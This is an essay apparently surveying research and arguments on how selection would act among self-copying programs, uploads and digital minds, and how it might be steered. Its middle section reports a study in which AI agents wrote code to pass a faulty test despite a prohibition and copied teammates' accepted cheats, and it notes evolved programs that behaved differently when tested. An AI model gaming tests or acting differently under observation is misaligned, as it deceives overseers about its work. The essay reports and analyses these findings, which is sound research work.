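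*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment that combined copying with useful work. The researchers divided 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, into 32 groups and gave each group a formula to calculate. Programs that calculated it correctly were more likely to get a chance to run alongside another program, but they still had to do the copying themselves.

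Copying and arithmetic both evolved, but at first they competed for space. The earliest successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the groups could solve fewer formulas. Programs that needed fewer bytes for copying later replaced them, which left room for arithmetic, and the number of formulas solved rose again. The reward for solving formulas sped up this change.

In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently when tested. The researchers penalised programs for running too long during the test but not afterwards. One input was nearly always zero outside the test and non-zero during it, and some programs stopped early only when it was non-zero. This did no harm, but the mechanism resembles the one that defeated Ofria's test.

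The formulas were simple, and 32 bytes left the programs little room to solve harder ones. The programs solved more of the hard formulas when the researchers did the copying for them. Developers who want useful software therefore have little reason to let how it copies itself evolve.

### When stealing doesn't pay

In *Tapes Together Strong* (September 2026), Jha, Cicala and colleagues gave similar programs a limited supply of energy. Each of 16,384 random programs received 24 units a round and used one unit for every instruction it ran. When two programs met, the one with more energy ran more often. An extra instruction, STEAL, let a program take energy from its partner, but a fifth of that energy was lost.

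Suppose copying requires 11 instructions and a theft takes 16 units of energy. If we ignore the energy used to run the STEAL instruction itself, a program's energy changes in one meeting as follows.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains more by stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that both steal gain less than two that don't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In standard models, stealing tends to prevail if partners meet at random and can't remember each other.

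In this experiment, stealing stayed rare even though partners met at random and had no memory. According to the researchers, thieves drained the energy they needed for copying, while programs that didn't steal built up reserves and could often overwrite a thief before it finished. But thieves persisted, averaging between about 8% and 31% of the population in one set of trials, depending on how much each theft took.

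The results depended on the rules. When some places received much more energy than others, populations in which programs met random partners ended up with simple programs and little energy, but populations in which programs met only their neighbours did well. In another version, the program with more energy always ran first, and programs could also share energy. Stealing became common in some of those runs. Sharing became common in others, where each program spent energy whenever its memory was used, even if its partner was running the code.

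The timing of the copying rule also mattered. In a simplified model, programs met and could steal energy from each other, and energy was wasted when both stole. Thieves took over if the right to copy depended on a program's energy after the meeting, and lost if it depended on its energy before. An employer who copied the uploads that earned the most last year would be using the rule under which thieves won. But the model has no contracts or courts, and an employer could check how the uploads earned the money.

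These programs were cooperative only in the sense that they didn't steal energy. They still reproduced by overwriting one another.

### Cheating that spreads without copying minds

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions prohibited cheating. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass that test.

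When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the rejected cheats in the record also cheated.

Vaid also put one cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

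This was imitation rather than reproduction, since the models never changed and cheats left no more copies of themselves than honest agents did. The covariance term in the Price equation was zero, and all the change came from agents behaving differently from one round to the next.

The habit also faded easily. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat continued to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. This suggests that copying an agent with its whole conversation could pass on the habit, and that selection could then act on it, as it could on habits an upload learned before being copied.

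All of the experiments involved programming problems with a faulty test, and most used a single OpenAI model and began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Models also behaved differently from one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### From tiny programs to minds that plan

The experiments with self-copying programs show that selection can begin without anyone designing it, once programs can copy themselves and must compete for space. But people built all of these worlds and chose what programs could do to one another. A self-copying AI system is more likely to arise because someone gives a system the ability to copy itself, or because the system writes the necessary software, than to emerge from random code.

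These experiments also show that selection favours whatever gets copied or earns a high score, even if it is useless to the people running the experiment. Whether this produces parasites or cooperation depends on the rules. In Tierra, programs could use their neighbours' code without penalty, and parasites spread. In Jha and colleagues' main experiment, theft left thieves short of energy for copying, and it stayed rare. So neither Hendrycks's prediction that competition will make AI systems selfish nor the hope that cooperation will win can be a general law.

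These results are weak evidence about uploads and advanced AI systems, because the programs were tiny and couldn't reason about the future. A 32-byte program can't predict what will happen if it steals, make a promise, or decide that it has enough copies. Behaviour improves only because less successful programs leave fewer copies. Uploads could foresee that mutual theft would make them all poorer, agree to stop, and pay someone to enforce the agreement. They could also form a gang, or behave honestly until they were strong enough to steal safely. Ofria's programs got past his test only after selection had removed the ones that failed, but an upload could read about the test and work out how to pass the first time.

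## Which traits would selection favour, and would they be good ones?

Selection among uploads would begin with human minds, so the first traits to spread would be ones that some people already have. The clearest example is a willingness to accept low pay, because uploads who had it would leave more copies. In his 1994 essay, Hanson tried to work out which other traits would spread and where the process would lead.

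### What uploads would come to want

Investors could change the values of uploads faster than blind selection would. To get her money back, a lender can look for capable people with extreme or easily changed attitudes and pay for copies of them, rather than wait for unsuitable uploads to fail. Hanson expects the attitudes of a few such people to become the norm. After that, values could change only as fast as uploads' attitudes shifted with age or under harsh conditions.

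Hanson expects selection to favour, in the long run, lineages that get the highest return on everything they buy, including copies, training and rest. Uploads who copied themselves just because they liked the idea would multiply for a while and then run short of money, while those reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind from the start. Rest and pleasure would survive as far as they paid for themselves. Hanson calls anything beyond that "frills" and expects it to disappear.

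Selection would also change attitudes to death. Suppose it costs $20,000 to make a copy and run it for a year. The copy has a 10% chance of earning $300,000 and a 90% chance of earning nothing, in which case it is evicted from its hardware and stops running. Most people would refuse to make a copy that would probably die within a year. But a lineage that made 1,000 of them would spend $20 million and could expect to earn about $30 million, though about 900 of the copies would be evicted. Hanson expects the future to belong to uploads who regard eviction as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk.

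The same lineages would be careful with their total wealth. Suppose one of them can bet repeatedly on a venture that has an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it. If it bets everything each time, its chance of having anything left after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. If it bets a fraction f of its wealth each time, the typical growth rate per round is

g = ½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is a quarter, and the lineage's typical wealth then grows about 360-fold in 100 rounds. Hanson makes the general point in a footnote that selection should favour roughly logarithmic values for short-term returns, because long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of those returns.

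He thinks the wish for children would be among the hardest values to change. But a child would be a poor investment when anyone could copy a trained adult, so lineages that kept having children would tend to shrink relative to others. He warns people who don't want many copies of themselves that they may leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

We admire some of these traits, such as thrift, patience and courage. The worry is that selection would reward returns to the lineage, and a copy's experiences would affect selection only if they affected those returns. In the example, the lineage does equally well whether the 900 evicted copies were calm or terrified, as long as terror didn't make them work worse.

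### The mindless outsourcers

Hanson's predictions assume that minds stay whole. He thinks the outcome is much harder to predict once engineers can merge copies or split off parts of them, which is where the first of Bostrom's two scenarios begins.

1. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves.
2. Engineers learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds.
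3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads.
4. Uploads begin to rent abilities they used to have. One of them stops doing arithmetic, then hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally hires an executive module to read her goals and manage her life.
5. Uploads who still do their own thinking become like people who knit their own cardigans. They enjoy it, but it costs more than buying the same thing, so they gradually lose to competitors who outsource.

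Selection might leave entities smaller than a human mind, like a single module, or much larger, like a colony of them. Bostrom argues that we would value such entities for their own sake only if they were conscious. We close companies that no longer benefit anyone without thinking we have killed somebody, and a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain does not wrong the part. A society could therefore be richer and cleverer than any that exists today and still be, in his word, "uninhabited". He would consider this a disaster because none of the machines could feel anything, not because they were made of silicon.

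In the 1960s, Sol Spiegelman's laboratory gave a virus's RNA the enzyme and raw materials needed to copy it, then repeatedly moved samples to fresh test tubes, which favoured the strands that copied fastest. The RNA lost most of its genes because it no longer needed them. *Technology will destroy human nature* uses these "Spiegelman's monsters" to illustrate how AI systems that ignored human life and property might defeat those that respected them. They are a better analogy for outsourcing, since the RNA lost functions that something else had started to provide.

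The scenario's doubtful step is from losing abilities to losing consciousness. People already leave arithmetic to calculators without becoming less conscious. An upload could rent every skill she needed and still enjoy the results. She would disappear only if a business could do without a conscious customer, perhaps by keeping her goals in a file and letting the executive module pursue them. That seems possible, but Bostrom does not show that it would be more efficient. Whether a colony of modules would be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is right.

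### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. He lists what might disappear, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport. People developed a taste for these things when it helped them survive and reproduce. In future, the fittest minds might be those that spend every waking moment on dull, repetitive tasks, improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

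The pressure against leisure would be strongest when wages were close to subsistence. Take an upload who costs $100 a day to run and earns $120 if she works all the time. She saves $20, which she can put towards a copy of herself. If she spends 5% of her time playing music and it doesn't make her a better worker, she earns $114 and saves only $14, so she can afford 30% fewer copies. If full-time work paid $400 a day, the same amount of music would reduce her savings by less than 7%. So whether uploads kept their hobbies would depend partly on how far wages fell.

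This could be worse for the uploads themselves than the outsourcing scenario, in which nothing is conscious and so nothing suffers. Conscious workers could suffer a great deal if they hated their work.

### Is evolution's good record reassuring?

Bostrom does not trust evolution's good record because observers would see a good record whatever the odds had been. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that intelligent life evolves on half of all planets with life or on one in a thousand. She then learns that it evolved on her own planet. She would have observed this in either case, so by Bostrom's reasoning she should still think the two possibilities equally likely.

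Some philosophers would disagree because they think we should favour theories on which more observers exist. Bostrom himself concedes that the details of evolutionary history might contain better evidence.

The survival of art and friendship today is also weak evidence that they still increase fitness. Human tastes have not adapted to modern conditions, as the small families of rich countries show. We may still dance only because too few generations have passed for selection to remove the taste for it. But Bostrom points out that this can't be the whole explanation, because people already did apparently useless things in the Stone Age, when their tastes presumably suited their surroundings.

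### Would art survive as a way of showing off?

One explanation for the apparently useless things is that they display qualities that are otherwise hard to see. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of a large tail, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthy mates. Poems, parties and jokes may similarly show that someone is clever, rich or well connected. If uploads also needed to impress one another, they might keep art and play for that reason, but Bostrom has three doubts about this.

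- Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce by copying.
- Advanced minds may have cheaper ways to prove their qualities. Banks already rely on account statements more than on expensive suits and watches, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly.
- Some costly displays have no value apart from what they signal. Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America competed by publicly destroying their own wealth, and young men show off by fighting. Future displays might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

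The doubt about mating is the weakest, since people also show off to employers, allies and rivals. The doubt about auditing seems the strongest, especially for uploads. To find out whether an upload was a good lawyer, someone could run a copy of her on a test case for an hour instead of judging her by displays of talent such as poetry. But audits can fail, as Ofria found when his programs evolved to pass his tests, so displays that are hard to fake might still be in some demand.

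### Two ways to lose

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for conscious beings that spend some of their resources on things worth having for their own sake. Rivals could beat them in two senses. The rivals might take everything the eudaemonic agents owned, so that the eudaemonic agents died out. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive, perhaps without falling in number, but own an ever smaller share of the world.

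The second sense is easy to miss because the losers can be getting richer all the time. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 90% of all wealth. Their rivals' wealth doubles every month, while theirs grows 10% more slowly, which here means nine doublings for every ten of their rivals'. After t months, the ratio of their wealth to their rivals' is

E/R = 9 · 2^(−0.1t)

| Time | Eudaemonic share | Their wealth, compared with the start |
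|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 1 |
| 1 year | 80% | 1,800 times |
| 2 years | 63% | 3.2 million times |
| 3 years | 43% | 5.7 billion times |
| 5 years | 12% | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ times |
| 8 years 2 months | 1% | 3.6 × 10²⁶ times |

The size of the decline depends on how many times the rivals' wealth doubles. If their wealth doubled every 15 years, the same decline would take nearly 1,500 years.

Bostrom regards even the second kind of defeat as a disaster because of what the rivals would do with the other 99%. He compares them to a fire, consuming space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. He also doubts that eudaemonic agents could stop much more powerful neighbours from robbing them, openly or by influencing the law.

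But rivals who increase total wealth may leave eudaemonic agents better off. Bostrom gives the example of robots that own property but feel nothing. If they built things that nobody else would have built, and traded with everyone, eudaemonic agents could end up with more resources, even though their share of the total was smaller. Eudaemonic agents lose out only to the extent that rivals take something those agents would otherwise have had.

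### Traps that nobody wants

This could happen even if nobody wanted a world without fun. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) collects examples of systems that nobody can leave on their own, even though everyone inside might hate them. Alexander takes the name Moloch, which belonged to an ancient demon, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. A filter removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. Each farmer earns $700 a month if everyone filters and nothing if nobody does. Yet any farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. The farmers can sign a pact to use filters, but each would prefer that only the others sign.

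Uploads could lose their leisure in the same way. Those who gave up music to work longer would get ahead until others did the same. The extra work would then lower pay, and everyone would be about as poor as before but without music. In a passage LessWrong uses to explain the idea, Alexander says this continues until people have sacrificed every value that can be traded for an advantage.

Selection makes the trap harder to escape. A fish farmer who disliked pollution could keep his filter on and accept a smaller profit. But if the richest farms kept buying out the poorest, farmers like him would gradually disappear from the lake.

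Alexander's conclusion depends on how much good traits hurt a mind's ability to compete. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out, we need to know how uncompetitive different kinds of goodness are, and how well minds more intelligent than ours would coordinate. Most real competition is also far from perfect. Companies and countries often have enough spare money or power to behave decently, or wastefully, and still survive. Uploads might have less to spare, because copies of the same lawyer would offer clients exactly the same service.

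*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are, for example, only 95% selfish. Taken literally, this would not save the lake. A farmer who cared about other people's losses 5% as much as her own would count the harm from switching off her filter as about $50, far less than the $299 she would gain. But she might be willing to pay a few dollars a month for an inspector who could fine polluters. A little unselfishness could therefore be enough if it led people to fund enforcement, but not if everyone had to resist temptation alone.

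### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies similar reasoning to the settlement of space. He wanted to explain why telescopes show so many unused resources if alien civilisations are common. In his model, ships called "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, build colonies and send out more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each belongs to whoever arrives first.

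Whatever most colonists want, the ones at the front will be those who got there fastest. Let x be the distance a seed travels, T the time from one landing to the next, N the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. The frontier settles into whatever behaviour gives the highest

x/T, provided that N/A ≥ 1

At the very front, an average of one seed per colony survives (N/A = 1). If more survived, some colonists could leave earlier with fewer seeds, and their descendants would take over the front. So each colony grows enormously, turns its growth into seeds, and on average loses all but one of them.

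Tough seeds are extremely valuable in this race. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the trip, a seed that can penetrate twice as far has a one in a million chance of surviving, and one that can penetrate four times as far has a one in a thousand chance. Colonists would therefore put huge effort into making seeds faster or tougher, even if that left nothing for anyone to enjoy.

Hanson argues that colonists who fell behind would try to catch up rather than stay and build lasting civilisations, as long as they kept their ancestors' preferences. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The trunks represent resources that can't support rapid growth, which may include most starlight. Slower settlers with different values could use those resources, so the disaster is less complete than the paper's title suggests. Hanson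 acknowledges that he did not model such settlers carefully.

Critics have questioned whether the race would be so wasteful. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that the pressure might apply only at the borders between regions, not in their interiors. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would need to work out a model. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model involves many short trips, which give selection many generations to act on. If colonists could travel very far in one trip, there would be few generations and selection might be weaker. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) says that frontier behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

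Colonists who wanted happy lives could also race first and enjoy themselves later. Instructions to build a good society would add very little to a seed that already carried a vast library of technology. If they slowed the seed by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years. The race would eventually end, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. This is a good answer to the claim that colonists with good values must be too slow to compete. But they would have to keep their original purpose for billions of years, and they would still use up some of the shared resources on the way.

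### Which good traits could pay for themselves?

Consciousness might survive because it is useful. Natural selection produced it in animals, perhaps because it helps them combine information or deal with new situations. If so, a business that replaced its conscious workers with unconscious modules would do worse. This would count against the outsourcing scenario, but consciousness may be useful only to minds built from neurons, or may be a side effect of how those minds work. Faithful uploads would be less likely to lose consciousness than edited ones, since nobody could remove it without changing how they were organised. Even if some jobs required consciousness, there might be only a few conscious managers among billions of unconscious modules.

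Enjoyment might also be useful. When Alexander worried that employers would remove everything but work from uploads' minds, Hanson answered that breaks and friendships make people more productive. This fits his prediction that selection would remove only the frills, but it supports only as much leisure as employers would choose to provide, which may be much less than we would want. Uploads might also come to love the work itself, which should reassure someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure, but not someone who also values variety, love and art.

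Even if feelings are useful, they may not be pleasant. An upload needs to prefer success to failure, but it could do so because success feels wonderful and failure dull, or because success feels bearable and failure agonising. If both kinds of upload worked equally well, selection would not favour the happier one. How pleasant their feelings were might then depend on which people employers happened to copy first, and on how employers edited the copies.

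Cooperation can be an advantage too, as it was for the programs in Jha and colleagues' experiment, among which stealing stayed rare. This is a reply to Alexander's traps and to Hendrycks's prediction that selection will make AI systems selfish, but it does little to answer either of Bostrom's scenarios. Unconscious modules could still keep their contracts, and exhausted workers could still treat one another fairly. Cooperation would help only if eudaemonic agents used it to protect themselves. Bostrom suggests this might happen in a war over resources, in which rival coalitions might bargain for allies. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to a coalition, eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side could be safe for good.

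Hanson argues that uploads living at subsistence could still have lives worth living. Most people in history were poor by modern standards, and few of them seem to have wished that they had never been born. This argument applies to the all-work scenario but not to outsourcing, in which nobody is left to have a life. It is also weaker for uploads than for historical peasants, who had festivals, songs and children. Selection would favour uploads who valued life even when it was hard, so if they said they were glad to be alive, that would be weaker evidence that their lives were good. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson writes that if people study these descendants closely and still want to disown them, he can't confidently say they are wrong.

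Finally, a small share of vast wealth might be enough for eudaemonic agents. In the example of the two groups, the economy would need all of the Sun's energy after about four years if its energy use grew in line with its wealth. Eudaemonic agents would still own about a quarter of the wealth then. For their share to fall to 1%, it would have to keep shrinking while the economy expanded far beyond the solar system. So a modest disadvantage in growth need not reduce their share to almost nothing before growth slows down.

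That is a strong reply to the second sense of losing, in either scenario, for anyone who mainly wants good lives to continue. It is less persuasive for someone like Bostrom, who cares about everything the rest of the wealth could have supported. It also assumes that the eudaemonic agents could keep what they own even after growth stopped, when their rivals could gain only at someone else's expense.

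## Could selection be stopped or steered?

People could try to change the rules of competition between digital minds if it would otherwise remove much of what they value. Bostrom rejects the idea that the fittest minds would deserve to inherit the world. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, but nobody would call that a good outcome. He also denies that the theory of evolution makes the loss of what people value inevitable, since laws and customs already affect who leaves descendants. He sees two ways to protect eudaemonic agents, the conscious minds that still make time for play and art. One is to prevent harmful variants from appearing, and the other is to change which traits are fit.

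### Preventing harmful variants

Exact copying would not be enough to stop selection, because uploads would also change through learning, editing and the recombination of modules, in ways nobody could fully predict. An upload who loves music when she is scanned may care only about work a few decades later. Preventing such changes would require banning experiment, enhancement and social change. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

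Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly make thousands of copies of themselves and give up their leisure to get ahead. If a few of them uploaded, perfect copying would preserve their ambitions along with everyone else's values. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population, so he expects prevention to play only a supporting role. Governments might, for example, ban powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values. Such a ban could achieve more than a similar rule for uploads, because developers influence an AI system's motives from the start. But one developer who ignored it could undo much of the benefit.

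### Making good traits pay

Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban on outsourcing mental work to modules, since a ban would also cover the many jobs that modules might do better than whole minds. A tax would discourage outsourcing that brought little benefit while leaving the most beneficial uses in place. Governments could use the revenue to subsidise eudaemonic minds, which would need to be the fittest only in enough lines of work to keep a secure place in the economy.

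Suppose all investments earn a return r. Eudaemonic agents reinvest 90% of their returns and spend the rest on music and holidays, while their rivals reinvest everything. If a government takes a fraction τ of the rivals' returns, the two groups' wealth grows at these rates:

eudaemonic agents: 0.9r
rivals: (1 − τ)r

A 10% levy makes the rates equal. In the earlier example, the eudaemonic agents' share of all wealth fell from 90% to 1% in about eight years. With this levy, it would have stayed at 90%.

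The levy could be lower if the government gave the money to the eudaemonic agents and they invested all of it. If they own a share s of all wealth, the necessary rate is

τ = 0.1 × s

This is 5% if they own half of everything and 1% if they own a tenth. Protecting a small minority would therefore be cheap.

Deciding who qualifies for a subsidy would be harder. No known test shows whether a digital mind is conscious, and the subsidy would favour whatever inspectors accepted as eudaemonic. Ofria's programs evolved to behave differently when he tested them, and uploads might similarly do just enough eudaemonic activities, such as holding concerts, to qualify. A tax on outsourcing would be easier to administer, because inspectors could check records of who had rented which modules, but it would do nothing about conscious workers who never stop working.

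### Why not leave it to the market?

People who value art can already spend their own money on it, and governments don't usually tax investment to make people enjoy themselves. Bostrom gives three reasons why voluntary spending might not be enough to protect eudaemonic agents.

First, property rights may fail. Bostrom expects eudaemonic agents to suffer most of the losses from theft, because they would be less productive. Also, nobody yet owns most of space.

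The second is value drift. If 1% of eudaemonic agents in each generation became interested only in growth, and nobody changed in the other direction, only 37% would remain eudaemonic after 100 generations. Bostrom suggests that uploads could protect themselves with safety pacts. Before editing her mind, an upload would make a copy of herself and give it the power to reverse the edit if it disapproved of the result. This could work for a single edit, but gradual changes might be harder to catch, especially if the copy also changed while it was watching.

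Bostrom's third reason is free riding. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to ensure that minds capable of enjoyment still existed in the distant future, and $10 each would be enough. No one person's $10 makes a noticeable difference, so each is tempted to keep it and let the others pay. If they all do, the money is never raised, although each would have preferred that everyone pay.

### Would the whole world have to take part?

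A single country could introduce the levy, but Bostrom argues that selection would then act between countries. A country whose citizens spend part of their income on enjoyment invests less than one whose citizens invest everything, so its share of the world economy shrinks. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton has one decision-making power at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance. He also counts a shared moral code, if it includes provisions for its enforcement.

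The table shows what could happen to a region that starts with half the world's wealth. The region collects the levy and gives the money to its eudaemonic agents, who invest it, so their share of the region's wealth stays constant. Everyone outside the region reinvests everything and doubles their wealth each month.

| Eudaemonic share within the region | Levy | Region's share of world wealth after five years |
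|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 1% | 40% |

The levy only moves money between investors, so the region falls behind because of what its eudaemonic agents spend. A region with a small eudaemonic minority therefore declines slowly. If wealth doubled every 15 years instead of every month, the same changes would take 900 years. Bostrom is right about the direction of change, but a region might have centuries to find another solution.

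It might also have much less time than the table suggests. Businesses could move to places without the levy. Bostrom adds that governments might foresee being overtaken by their rivals and abandon such policies long before it happened.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers alternatives to a world government. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

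Assadi argues that a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future. An alliance strong enough to end competition permanently would count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, so the second possibility challenges him less than it seems to. The advantage for defenders is a real exception, because a region that nobody could conquer could keep its holidays however rich its neighbours became.

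Assadi also suggests a rough way to estimate the risk. If nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future, its probability is at least the chance that all three safeguards will be missing. Someone who gave each safeguard a 50% chance of being missing, given that the earlier ones were, would get a minimum of 12.5%. The result depends entirely on the guesses, and an evolutionary future could still be good. But the calculation shows that someone would have to be very confident in at least one of the safeguards to dismiss the possibility.

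### Alliances, defences and limits on copying

People sometimes escape traps like the one that caught Alexander's fish farmers. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divide their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for the places and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They policed the system themselves. But fishers can see who is in their place, while countries would have to find out what was happening inside one another's data centres.

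They would also need to trust one another's promises. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give that country 60% of the disputed land instead of fighting. The larger share makes it stronger, and it may later demand the rest. Digital minds could avoid this problem if they could inspect one another and verify that an ally would never change sides. Bostrom's permanent wartime alliances would depend on such verification, though he would rather create one without the war. Assadi doubts that inspection would necessarily be easy. If future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains.

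Isolation and weapons have sometimes protected ways of life that would have lost in open competition. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept theirs partly because farmers could not reach them. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A eudaemonic minority might likewise deter much richer neighbours. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, but that will take tens of billions of years. Until then, an enemy could attack the chips, power stations and cables that uploads would depend on.

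Limits on copying would act on selection more directly. If every upload could make the same number of copies and none died early, the hardest workers would leave no more copies than anyone else. Limits would also stop the population from outgrowing its resources. Shulman and Bostrom argue that mass-produced digital minds could have enormous claims on everyone else's resources, which is another reason to control their numbers.

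If uploads could sell their copying permits, the richest lineages would buy them and selection would start again. Hanson expected secret copying, which a government would also have to detect. Detection might be fairly easy at first, because the 12,500 chips needed to run one upload would draw almost nine megawatts, enough for several thousand homes. It would become harder as hardware improved. A country that limited copying could also fall behind one that did not.

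### Clans of copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests that uploads might end the competition themselves by forming superorganisms, groups of related uploads who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some might agree with Parfit that deletion matters little if a recent copy survives. Others might care more about a cause than about themselves. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on with her life.

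Shulman thinks such clans would have large economic advantages. He estimates that running a fresh copy of a rested member for each short task, as in Sotala's example, might raise productivity severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. Clans could also try thousands of teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. A clan that had developed a better worker could limit the number of copies and keep wages high without needing a court to stop members from copying themselves, because all the members would share the same aims.

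Clans could also avoid a weakness of human governments, whose officials and soldiers may change their minds. A clan could run each police officer for a short time, then replace her with a fresh copy from the same saved file before her loyalties had time to shift. Shulman describes how two clans that distrusted each other could use this method to enforce a treaty.

1. Each clan supplies copies for joint inspection teams.
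2. The teams run inside a program whose code both clans can read, and both can check that nobody has tampered with the inspectors' view of the outside world.
3. The teams look for violations, and every inspector has an independent way to raise the alarm.
4. Their messages are short and public, so that nobody can use them to smuggle out secrets.
5. The clans regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, so they forget whatever secrets they have seen.

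More clans could join until the arrangement covered the world. Shulman thinks they would want this because they might otherwise face endless pressure to try risky edits to their own minds.

A shared program may be less trustworthy than it looks. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for checking nuclear warheads before their destruction. The software had to look sound to expert judges but secretly accept fakes. The winning program could be made to accept an object containing very little nuclear material, which would have let a country keep more weapons than its treaty allowed. Clans would need to be much better at finding such tricks than their rivals were at hiding them.

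Hanson objects in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Families and teams often share values, but nations do much less, and the whole world hardly at all. Copies in different jobs would learn different things, and it might be impossible to merge what they learned into one mind. A clan that kept deleting them and returning to a single version would therefore lose many useful innovations. Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits. For example, before being copied, a mind could agree that its copies would stop running when their money ran out, without feeling any devotion to a clan. He expects clans to be somewhat larger than today's close-knit groups but sees no reason for them to take over the world.

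Hanson's objection is convincing for ordinary business, where most work doesn't require self-sacrifice, but less so for war. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Most people would find such an attack unthinkable, but a clan could regard the losses as little worse than its daily deletions and replace the lost copies later. So the nuclear threat that protects a small country from ordinary neighbours might not deter a clan.

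Clans could end the competition and still leave a bad world. They would have won partly because their members didn't mind being deleted, and selection might have changed their other values before they began to cooperate. Shulman acknowledges this danger and suggests choosing, testing and educating the first uploads carefully, so that any clans descended from them would start with humane values.

### Could patience be enough?

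The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that competition doesn't have to change values very much, even without a world government. Shulman had made a similar argument about space colonists who race first and enjoy themselves later.

1. Anyone who wants to shape the distant future must first survive and gather resources, whatever she wants to use them for.
2. A patient altruist and a patient egoist would therefore save, invest and defend themselves in much the same way.
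3. Selection can't favour one over the other if they behave alike, so it favours patience rather than selfishness.
4. Evolution on Earth has worked differently because animals rarely plan for distant goals and can't reliably pass their values on to their offspring. Digital minds might be able to do both.

Saving makes a big difference in the example of the levy. If the eudaemonic agents reinvested everything for eight years, they would still own 90% of all wealth without government help. If they spent 10% of their returns throughout, they would own about 1%.

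But the plan works only if it eventually becomes safe to stop saving. Space colonists could stop once they had claimed everything within reach, if they could defend it. Uploads on Earth might never reach that point. For as long as their rivals kept investing, eudaemonic agents would have to do the same, and they would work all the time and have no fun.

They would also need to be able to postpone whatever they valued. Consciousness is harder to postpone than a holiday, because if unconscious modules did better business, an upload would have to let them run her affairs and trust them to restart her later. Even agents who stayed conscious might stop caring about music after centuries of working instead. They could save copies of their earlier selves as a safeguard, but somebody would still have to choose to run those copies and give them the money.

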